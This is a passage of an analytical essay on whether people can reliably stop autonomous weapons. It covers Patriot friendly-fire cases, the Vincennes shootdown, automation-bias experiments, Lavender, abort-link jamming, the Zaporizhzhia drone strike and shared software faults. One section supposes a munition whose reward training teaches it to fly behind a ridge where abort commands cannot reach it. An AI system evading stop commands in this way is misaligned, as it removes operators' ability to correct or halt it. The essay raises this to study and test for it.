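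In the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 less than two weeks later, the operators had even less information. Radar interference had created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. After the officer in charge gave a "ready" order that unintentionally released the attack, the interceptor flew out, switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the jet. By Hawley's account, the people on the ground had been looking at a symbol for an object that did not exist, rather than misidentifying an F/A-18, and he doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

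An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The board may well have been right about the evidence, but a reviewer needs to know whether an ordinary officer would have put it together in the seconds available. Neither one officer's failure to do so nor the judgment of a board that already knows the answer can settle that.

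The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and found that the system was poorly matched to the war. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust its software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in thirty days they faced nine ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. For coalition aircraft, the same performance meant two losses in about 41,000 flights. A Patriot crew that always believed the system would have been right nine times in eleven, and could understandably come to think of it as reliable.

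Training had made Patriot crews more dependent on the automatic mode. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this account. But the Defense Science Board also asked for more operator involvement and control, and *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal) reports that the board's findings reinforced those of the laboratory team, which wanted effective operator control and more expert crews.

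The Army now has trainees practise incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as scripted. In his view, an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. By that reasoning, the munition in veto mode with a poorly prepared operator would belong in the "full autonomy" column, whatever its maker calls it.

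### A crew that misread correct data

In both Patriot cases, the machine was wrong and people followed it. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

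The cruiser's Aegis air-defence system recorded what its sensors picked up. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared those recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and answering transponder queries with a civilian code. Crew in the ship's combat information centre had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

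The error developed in steps. Bandar Abbas was a military airfield as well as a civilian one, and American intelligence had warned that Iran had moved F-14s there. One sailor reported a military transponder code, but the recordings do not show the airliner sending one. The investigators thought his equipment was probably still querying the area around the airfield and had picked up a different aircraft. The crew checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left nearly half an hour late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged him, but the crew did not pursue the idea. After that, they took new information as confirmation of an attack. Fogarty's report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

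The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than seven times as long as the munition's whole approach took. During that time he was fighting a gun battle and receiving reports from people who had already made up their minds.

The equipment was partly to blame. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to take two readings from a smaller display, some time apart, to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A simple arrow showing this might have corrected the crew's mistaken belief about the aircraft. The same aircraft did not look like a threat on the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain was not in the gun battle. This compares only two ships, but it suggests that expectation and workload did more harm than the quality of the radar data.

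The Vincennes case is strong evidence that having a person in charge is not a sufficient safeguard. People made every decision that mattered, and an extra rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because the captain approved the attack. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and recorded its codes correctly, but the crew had to identify the aircraft, so the case doesn't show that Aegis would have spared the airliner by itself.

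### Experiments on deference to a machine

Accidents show that people can fail to object, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers have to give many people advice that the researchers know is wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission. Participants watched eight grey images of possible destinations, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

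| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Uninformative advice reduced people's accuracy from well above chance to barely above it in the laboratory, and to below chance online. When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time and felt more confident in it, although the agreement was equally uninformative. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the operator has checked anything.

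In the laboratory experiment, participants who kept their initial judgment when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed their minds. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their minds more often. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds in 68 per cent of disagreements, and a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box did so in 65 per cent. This suggests that operators would be only slightly less likely to defer to a munition because its display has no face or voice.

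Participants who had first said "civilian" were less likely to change their answer than those who had first said "enemy", which is mildly reassuring. Switches from sparing to killing were still far from rare.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger study of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with either seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds, they then received a randomly correct or incorrect suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

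People switched their answer after 23 per cent of suggestions. This looks much lower than in the robot experiments, but it includes suggestions that agreed with them. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had just confirmed, people switched in about 45 per cent of disagreements.

Even that figure does not measure automation bias alone, because respondents could barely do the task and so had good reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would get 2.5. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time with AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Harder rounds increased switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

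The best-known result concerns people's background in AI, measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and use. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance that people switched their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge causing overconfidence. If the same pattern held for training, it would be a reason to be wary of half-day familiarisation courses. But the survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so those with the most background may differ in other ways.

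The survey included advice from a human analyst, which the robot experiments did not. When the survey described the adviser as fully tested, people switched more often for a human than for an algorithm. When it described the adviser as still in training, they switched more often for the algorithm. So part of people's apparent deference to machines is a general readiness to take advice, and replacing the software's recommendation with a colleague's would not necessarily make an operator more critical.

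### How far the laboratory carries over to combat

If the laboratory figures from Holbrook and colleagues applied directly to the munition, its operator would recognise the lorry unaided 72 per cent of the time and hold to that view in 42 per cent of those cases. The operator would then object to about 30 per cent of wrong attacks. With the other illustrative rates unchanged, the share of wrong attacks stopped would fall from 26 to 13 per cent, and approval mode would prevent 30 per cent of them instead of 60. These estimates are slightly too pessimistic because they assume that people who were right kept their view no more often than people who were wrong.

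There are good reasons not to use those numbers as a forecast. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. It tested participants' fading memory of a symbol they could no longer see, whereas the munition's operator can keep looking at the lorry as it grows on the screen. Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. A unit that reviews its strikes properly would find out what its weapon tends to get wrong, and operators who know that it confuses pipes with launch tubes can check for that mistake.

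Other differences suggest that real operators would catch fewer errors than the participants did. Participants committed themselves to an answer before hearing the robot's, so they had an opinion to defend. The munition's operator usually sees the label first and may never form an independent view. The robot also disagreed in half of all trials, which reminded participants throughout the twelve-decision session that an error was possible. Real errors may come once in several shifts, after hours in which agreeing was always right. Participants also had no commander waiting and did not believe that a missile was on its way.

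The studies also didn't test soldiers on duty. The first robot experiment used a university sample, the second recruited online, and Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is acceptable because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from other people. But according to the Patriot inquiries, those crews had been trained for years to trust the system, and different training could have taught them to doubt it. Because military training can change the result greatly in either direction, figures from civilians can't replace a measurement of the unit that will use the weapon. Publicly available data on how serving operators perform comparable tasks are hard to find.

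The direction of the effect does carry over. Many people abandon a correct answer when a machine contradicts them, even when they know that the machine can be wrong and that lives are supposed to depend on the answer. ARI argues that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping, which is somewhat more than the experiments support. In the robot experiments, people kept their answer in a third to two-fifths of disagreements. A safeguard that works a third of the time is still worth having, as long as nobody relies on it to work every time.

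### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The most discussed wartime evidence on human approval of strikes concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. According to his sources, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said that the army had checked a sample of the system's output and found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

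The Israeli military denies the central claim. It says that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it is lawful to attack. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they are detailed and come from several people, but the officers are anonymous and no outsider has been able to inspect the records.

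If the accounts are accurate, approval mode prevented almost none of the errors that mattered. Checking that a target is a man catches the error when the software has picked a woman by mistake, but not when it has wrongly marked a man as a militant, because he passes the check. The chance that an officer objects to that second kind of error is close to zero, however carefully the officer does the check.

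A twenty-second approval does not by itself show whether the operator would catch an error. An operator can recognise a lorry in that time, since people take in a simple scene in a few seconds. Judging whether a man belongs to an armed group means weighing phone records, contacts and past behaviour, which nobody can do in twenty seconds unless someone else has already analysed them. A reviewer who hears that approvals are brief should therefore ask what the operator is supposed to verify and whether the evidence for it is on the screen.

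This would not be a clear case of automation bias either. According to Abraham, the officers' superiors knew that about one name in ten was wrong and did not require a thorough check. An officer who approves names quickly under such a policy may not overtrust the software. Better displays and training help people who miss errors they want to catch, but do little where the chain of command has decided to accept the errors. Approval logs look the same in both situations, and a unit with excellent software would also approve 99 per cent of recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations that officers rejected would be more revealing, but neither the army nor its critics have published it.

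### Testing operators with planted errors

Before a weapon is used in war, testers can measure how often its operators catch errors. In an exercise, testers insert wrong recommendations among the right ones, without telling the operators which are wrong, and count how many the operators reject. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screeners notice them.

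Suppose twenty operators of the munition each judge 150 recommended attacks over several full shifts, and three of each operator's 150 are planted errors. That makes 60 errors in 3,000 recommendations. If the operators reject 36 of them, the rejection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 72 per cent. The interval should be somewhat wider in practice, because one careless operator can account for several misses.

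Keeping the planted errors rare makes the exercise expensive but also realistic. Testers could collect 60 planted errors from only 120 recommendations by making half of them wrong, but the operators would soon notice and distrust every recommendation. They would look far more vigilant than they will be in the third week of a deployment.

The testers also need to count how often operators reject correct recommendations. An operator who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones is telling them apart. An operator who rejects 60 per cent of both is not looking or can't see the difference, and would block most of the legitimate attacks.

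A second group should judge the same videos without the software's label. If they recognise 48 of the 60 lorries (80 per cent), while operators who see the label reject it for only 36, the label is preventing a quarter of the objections, and the unit should work on training, the display or its orders. If both groups manage only 36, the problem is the picture, and teaching operators about automation bias will not fix it.

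Testers should plant errors that the software really makes, such as mislabelling a farmer's lorry loaded with pipes, seen at dusk from a low angle. An obvious error, such as a school bus labelled as a tank, only tests whether the operator is paying attention. The conditions should also be realistic, including the number of munitions per operator, the hour of the shift and pressure from a commander who wants results. Testers can run some sessions with an instruction to strike quickly and some without, then compare how many errors operators catch to see how much an order to hurry would weaken the safeguard. They should repeat the exercise after major software updates, because software that makes fewer mistakes gives operators less practice at catching them.

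Each objection also needs a time stamp. An operator who rejects the lorry 13 seconds after lock-on has caught the error in approval mode, but in veto mode the objection counts only if there is still time to stop the strike.

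## Judging whether a stop command would arrive and be obeyed

Suppose the operator recognises the pipe lorry and presses the abort button in time. The invented munition will still hit the lorry if a jammer drowns out the signal, if the crew loaded the wrong security key that morning, or if the guidance software ignores messages during the dive. The last two factors in the formula cover these failures. C covers whether the command arrives, and W covers whether the weapon obeys it. Both concern equipment, so testers can measure them more easily than a person's judgement. But a test on a range without jamming, with the munition flying high and level, will overstate both.

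### From the button to the munition

The munition needs a receiver that works for as long as an abort could still help, and some drones don't have one. A designer may also program a weapon to stop accepting commands in the final dive so that an enemy can't interfere with it. The operator then loses the ability to abort just when the target is large enough on the screen to recognise.

The munition must also verify that the command comes from its own crew, because otherwise an enemy could avoid being hit by transmitting an abort command. Commonly, the crew loads a secret key into both the ground station and the munition before launch. The ground station uses the key to compute a short code from the command and a counter that rises with every message. The munition repeats the computation and accepts the command only if the codes match. The counter stops an enemy from recording one abort and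 replaying it later.

Authentication can also block genuine commands. If the crew loads yesterday's key, the munition will reject every abort as a forgery. Similar mistakes have happened, such as the codes missing from the Patriot battery in 2003. Sending a test abort on the ground before each launch would catch the mistake.

Finally, the software has to give the abort priority over the attack. Suppose the munition's guidance program corrects the steering 50 times a second to keep the lorry in the centre of the picture. If the abort merely adds one instruction to climb, the next correction will turn the munition back towards the lorry. The abort has to cut the guidance program off from the controls, even if that program has frozen. A separate circuit that can steer the munition away or disarm the warhead is more dependable than a few extra lines in the guidance program.

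### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the munition's receiver is using. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the strength of the jamming relative to the command is

J/S = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

Suppose the operator transmits at 1 watt from 6 kilometres away from the munition, and an enemy jammer transmits at 10 watts. While the munition searches 3 kilometres from the jammer, the noise it receives is 40 times as strong as the command. If it then dives at a lorry 500 metres from the jammer, still 6 kilometres from the operator, the noise is 1,440 times as strong. Engineers can build radios that pick out a command from much stronger noise, for instance by spreading it over many frequencies, but every design has a limit. The noise may stay within that limit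 throughout the search and exceed it during the dive. When the munition flies low, hills, trees and buildings can also block the operator's signal.

The share of a whole flight during which the link works is therefore a poor guide to C. The approach takes thirty seconds of a forty-minute flight, so a link that worked throughout the search but failed in every approach would still have worked for nearly 99 per cent of the time.

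The operator may see no sign that the abort link is jammed. Video travels from the munition to a receiver several kilometres behind the jammer, whereas the abort has to reach a munition close to it. If the two use different frequencies, the picture can stay clear while the abort fails to arrive. An abort contains much less data than video, so the ground station can send it many times. If each copy independently had a 30 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would arrive would be 97 per cent. The real chance is likely to be lower, because the copies all arrive within a second or two and a jammer that blocks the first will probably block the rest.

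Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to build weapons that need no radio link. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone without a link has nothing to jam and doesn't give away its operator's position. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, adds that the enemy can't take control of it. But without a link, the crew can't call off the attack either.

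Other ways of resisting jamming still let an operator send a stop command. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and can carry an abort command as well as video. The cable limits range and can snag or break. Since 2025 Russia has also used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Jamming therefore gives an army a reason to remove the link altogether but doesn't force it to, and range, cost and the danger to pilots may matter as much in that decision.

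### Losing the link before and after a person has chosen

If a drone with last-mile autonomy loses its link, nobody can correct the operator's choice or a tracking error in the remaining seconds. A drone with free selection that loses its link can still choose an object that no person has looked at. The invented munition could do this at any time in the forty minutes and anywhere in the 25 square kilometres. Neither drone can be stopped without a link, but the one with free selection has far more opportunities to strike the wrong target after losing it.

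Last-mile autonomy is now routine on both sides in Ukraine, and it is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module, starting at $150, that adds it to other makers' drones. The company says the module raises hit rates two to five times. There is much less evidence of drones freely choosing their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones, once in a "Terminator mode", killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 without human oversight.

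The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because, as Hindustan Times points out, they can use the same airframe, camera and computer. Official assurances may not help much either. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use its AI guidance, but that would also be true of a drone that finds its own target after somebody switches the software on.

The same program can also both follow an operator's chosen target and select its own. For example, a last-mile drone might lose its link, and smoke might then hide the launcher it was following. If the software ends the attack, it has kept to the operator's choice. If it looks for another vehicle that resembles a launcher, it is selecting its own target, even if the manufacturer describes it differently. Designers could instead make the drone break off whenever it loses contact, though that also has drawbacks.

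### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The best-documented strike by a weapon with no means of recall took place in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone, flew into the city with about five others. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the station. It hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

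Sources in a New York Times investigation published on 24 August believe that the drone's software chose its target, most likely propane tanks, as the drone neared the station. Readers can separate the evidence from the inferences using two summaries of the investigation, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*.

| Finding | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
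| About six drones flew together, and none sent radio signals | The region's military governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty that day |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined wreckage |
| The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia | The same people; reporters photographed the module in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
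| The computer held terrain images and code for recognising types of target, including propane tanks | Ukrainian officials, who say its contents were unencrypted |
| The drone was probably aiming for propane tanks | An inference by drone experts and military officials |

Meduza notes the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the New York Times article. Reporters could only examine hardware from similar drones that had failed to explode, and the link to the fatal one depends on Ukrainian officials. ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster, says the fatal drone survived in unexpectedly good condition. That is hard to reconcile with the explosion, and ČT24 may have confused the fatal drone with one of the unexploded ones.

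The missing antenna is weak evidence that the drone selected its own target, since a drone without one can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Antena 3 reports the counter-argument that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia computer, but this drone navigated by landmarks, and comparing its terrain images with live video could justify the computer even if the drone never selected a target. The code for recognising propane tanks is much better evidence that the drone selected targets, but only Ukrainian officials and specialists have described it.

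The accounts also differ on how much the software decided. According to Meduza, people chose the petrol station and the software selected which part of it to hit. Hindustan Times says that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Meduza's version gives the software much less freedom than the invented munition has. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, likewise called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

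On this evidence, the software did not misidentify its target. If it was steering the drone towards propane tanks at the petrol station, it had recognised what its makers trained it to recognise, and the drone then missed. Sending the drone there was a deliberate attack on what Ukrainian officials describe as a civilian target. It is unclear why Russia chose such targets for its tests. Officials say they also included military recruitment centres. Video from the drone could change the classification, for example by showing that the software had mistaken something on the wall for a propane tank.

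A working link might have saved the three people, because a pilot could have steered round the building or broken off the attack on seeing the wall. It would have done little to protect the petrol station, because the people at the controls would have been the ones who chose to attack it. The case shows that an army has probably used a weapon for which C is zero by design, but it gives no evidence of how often such weapons misidentify their targets.

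Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The strike was probably not an isolated experiment. Ukrainian air-defence experts say that test flights of AI-guided Molniyas began in May, and ČT24 reports that investigators have found several similar drones since the attack. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said that these drones had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea and had killed no civilians.

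### A drone boat that nobody could stop

People can lose control of a machine without enemy interference. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, DefenseScoop's original report, quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" for turning the engine on. The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

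Reuters later identified the builder as BlackSea Technologies. The Reuters report, carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, also describes a second accident a few weeks later, when one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying that software.

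Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes a more detailed account from elsewhere. According to this account, the boat's autonomy mode had somehow come on, and it required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. That rule is sensible in open water but could have caused the danger in the harbour, because a boat on a shorter towline can never get 80 metres from the vessel pulling it. It would keep pulling away and drag the other vessel with it. The rule doesn't explain why the boat afterwards turned and sped towards the captain in the water. Another towboat captain put his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes.

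The captain almost certainly noticed the problem, and three minutes is six times as long as the munition's approach. But although he was the person best placed to object, he had no way to take control of the boat. The published accounts don't say whether anybody else sent a stop command, so it's unknown whether the boat would have obeyed one. The accident also shows that the link itself is a risk, because a channel that can carry a stop command may also carry a command to start.

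### Whether a weapon might resist being stopped

Tech Policy Press describes the Navy boat as "rogue" and as having escaped human control. Such language can suggest a machine that acts to prevent people from stopping it, which is more alarming than a fault. Such a machine is possible in principle, but only with a particular kind of design.

The software would need information that helps it predict a stop, and control over something that affects whether the stop works, such as its route, radio or settings. Its developers would also have to select its behaviour using a score that stops reduce, either through training or by having the software compare plans during the mission.

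Suppose the developers of the invented munition train its route-planning software in simulation, with one point for a hit and none for anything else. A simulated operator aborts one attack in ten. On an open route, the munition stays in contact and hits in 90 per cent of the attacks that aren't aborted, so its average score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. On a route behind a ridge, abort commands can't reach it and it hits 85 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.85. Training will favour the ridge route, and the munition will learn to fly where nobody can stop it, even though it has no wish to survive. The developers could remove this incentive by giving each aborted attack the average score of a completed one on the open route, 0.9. The open route would then average 0.9, and training would favour it.

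In ordinary loss of control, such as a frozen program, the weapon ignores an abort regardless of how stopping would affect its score, and repairing the fault solves the problem. Resistance to aborts would vary with that effect. Testers could train one version with aborts that lower the score and another with aborts that don't, then compare how often each flies out of contact. They could also block the route behind the ridge and see whether the first version finds another way to lose its signal.

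No fielded weapon is publicly known to have resisted a stop in this way. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no receiver, so no stop command could have reached it. Hindustan Times says software that only recognises one class of object is enough to let a cheap drone make the final decision, but such software has no representation of an operator or an abort. The Navy boat's reported behaviour mostly fits a badly timed distance rule. Resistance will be a more serious concern for weapons whose software plans whole missions, particularly if it can change its own communications settings. For the weapons described here, missing receivers, jamming and faulty software are much more likely than resistance to make a stop fail.

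### The munition's overall chance of being stopped

The first calculation for the invented munition used rough guesses. Suppose its army has since tested the operators by planting errors, and tested the munition near a jammer. Operators object to 50 per cent of wrong attacks, and 80 per cent of their objections come in time. Only 70 per cent of the resulting stop commands arrive, because most are sent late in the approach, when the munition is low and close to the jammer. The munition obeys 98 per cent of the commands that reach it. These numbers are still illustrative, but they now reflect the conditions in which operators would send a stop command.

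P(stopped) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 0.27

| Step | Success rate | Attacks still stoppable, out of 1,000 | Share stopped if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees the error and objects | 50% | 500 | 55% |
| Objection comes in time | 80% | 400 | 34% |
| Command arrives | 70% | 280 | 39% |
| Munition obeys | 98% | 274 | 28% |

Of every 1,000 wrong attacks, people stop about 274, and the other 726 continue. The last column shows that operators catching every error would help most, doubling the share stopped. A perfect link would add about 12 percentage points, and perfect obedience would add less than one. But the army still needs evidence for the obedience rate. By the same reasoning as for rare classification errors, testers would need about 150 successful aborts in a row to support a figure of 98 per cent.

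The average also hides the difference between clear and jammed days. If 95 per cent of commands arrive on clear days and 45 per cent on jammed days, and the two are equally common, the average is 70 per cent. But the munition's operators would stop 37 per cent of wrong attacks on clear days and 18 per cent on jammed days. With no link, they would stop none, however alert they were.

In approval mode, unlike veto mode, a broken link prevents the attack, which protects the farmer but also the real launcher. If munitions keep running out of battery on a day of jamming, the commander has an obvious reason to switch to veto mode. The attacks will then go ahead, even though operators can stop fewer than one wrong strike in five that day.

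## Estimating how many strikes go wrong before the fault is halted

The 27 per cent chance of stopping a wrong attack applies to a single munition. An army that buys the invented munition will launch hundreds, all running the same software. If that software mistakes pipe lorries for rocket launchers, every munition can make the same mistake until somebody notices the pattern and halts the launches. The harm then depends on both the error rate and the number of munitions that attack before the halt.

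### Scharre's argument about shared faults

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares weapons that choose their own targets with weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. He assumes both normally work well and asks how much damage each could do when something goes wrong.

Scharre's argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a system with many closely linked parts, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw, often too fast for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal, a valve that workers had left closed and another that jammed open combined within 13 seconds. The operators took more than two hours to find the jammed valve. Software contains many errors that could combine in this way. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors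 per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines.

Scharre then points out that identical weapons contain identical flaws. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. This was a shared fault, meaning a defect present in every copy of a system, which can make all the copies fail in the same way at once. People's mistakes vary more, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake.

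Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before a person regains control. It depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, the speed of its attacks and the delay before someone corrects it. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. If both had the same faulty seeker, HARM would have about four and a half minutes to find a wrong target, and the Harpy more than two and a half hours. Each could destroy only one object, whereas a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out.

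Scharre concludes that a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each weapon made fewer mistakes than a person. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* similarly suggests that armies themselves have a reason to keep people in control, because of the risk of very rapid friendly fire.

The claim about identical flaws is hard to dispute, but the claim that accidents are inevitable doesn't help a reviewer estimate their rate, because any failure with a chance above zero will happen eventually, whether next week or in three hundred years. Scharre acknowledges that such chances are hard to estimate. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA staff put the risk of losing a shuttle anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. He also shows that a rate that seems small can still produce many mistaken attacks. A 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking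 a friendly aircraft would produce 200 attacks over two million encounters.

### One hundred munitions

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong strike. If the errors are independent, the average number of wrong strikes is 100 × 0.1, or 10, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. If the errors all come from a single fault that every munition shares, the average is still 10, but there is a 90 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 10 per cent chance of 100.

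| Errors | Average wrong strikes | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Chance of more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 10 | 24 | 12% | 10% |
| Fully shared | 10 | 30 | 90% | 10% |

The middle row is the most realistic. It assumes that each munition has a 2 per cent chance of a wrong strike on nine days in ten, and an 82 per cent chance on the tenth, when lorries are carrying irrigation pipes all over the district.

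Even a weak connection between errors matters in a large fleet. With n munitions, an error chance p and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two munitions,

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10, because 100 munitions form 4,950 pairs and the correlation within each pair adds to the variance.

Identical classifiers normally produce the same output for the same image, so their errors are independent only to the extent that their cameras record different things. A hundred munitions searching one farming district at dusk come close to the bottom row of the table. Spreading them over several districts and seasons moves them towards the top. A reviewer can tell which row applies from the test records, but not from the average error rate. Ten errors suggest a shared fault if they all occurred on one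 evening, and independence if they were scattered over ten days of testing.

Weapons that coordinate can also pass errors to one another. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours, which set the order in which they take targets. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may go out of turn and take its followers with it.

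### How long the launches continue

Suppose the army launches one munition every two minutes and halts 30 minutes after the first launch. It will have launched 15 munitions by then. If it launches all 100 together without a radio link, a halt after 30 minutes saves nobody. The launch rate matters as much as the delay, since at one launch every ten seconds the army would use its whole stock in 17 minutes.

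A working link lets the army recall munitions that are still searching. If each one searches for just under 20 minutes before it attacks, six of the 15 have struck by the time of the halt, and operators can recall the other nine.

When launches are spread out, a shared fault can do less harm on average than independent errors. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault is present, and 15 munitions are launched before the halt, the average is 1.5 wrong strikes. Independent errors, each with a 10 per cent chance, would average 10 over all 100 launches, because they would show no pattern that led anyone to stop. Scharre's worst case can therefore happen only if an army launches weapons faster than it learns what they hit.

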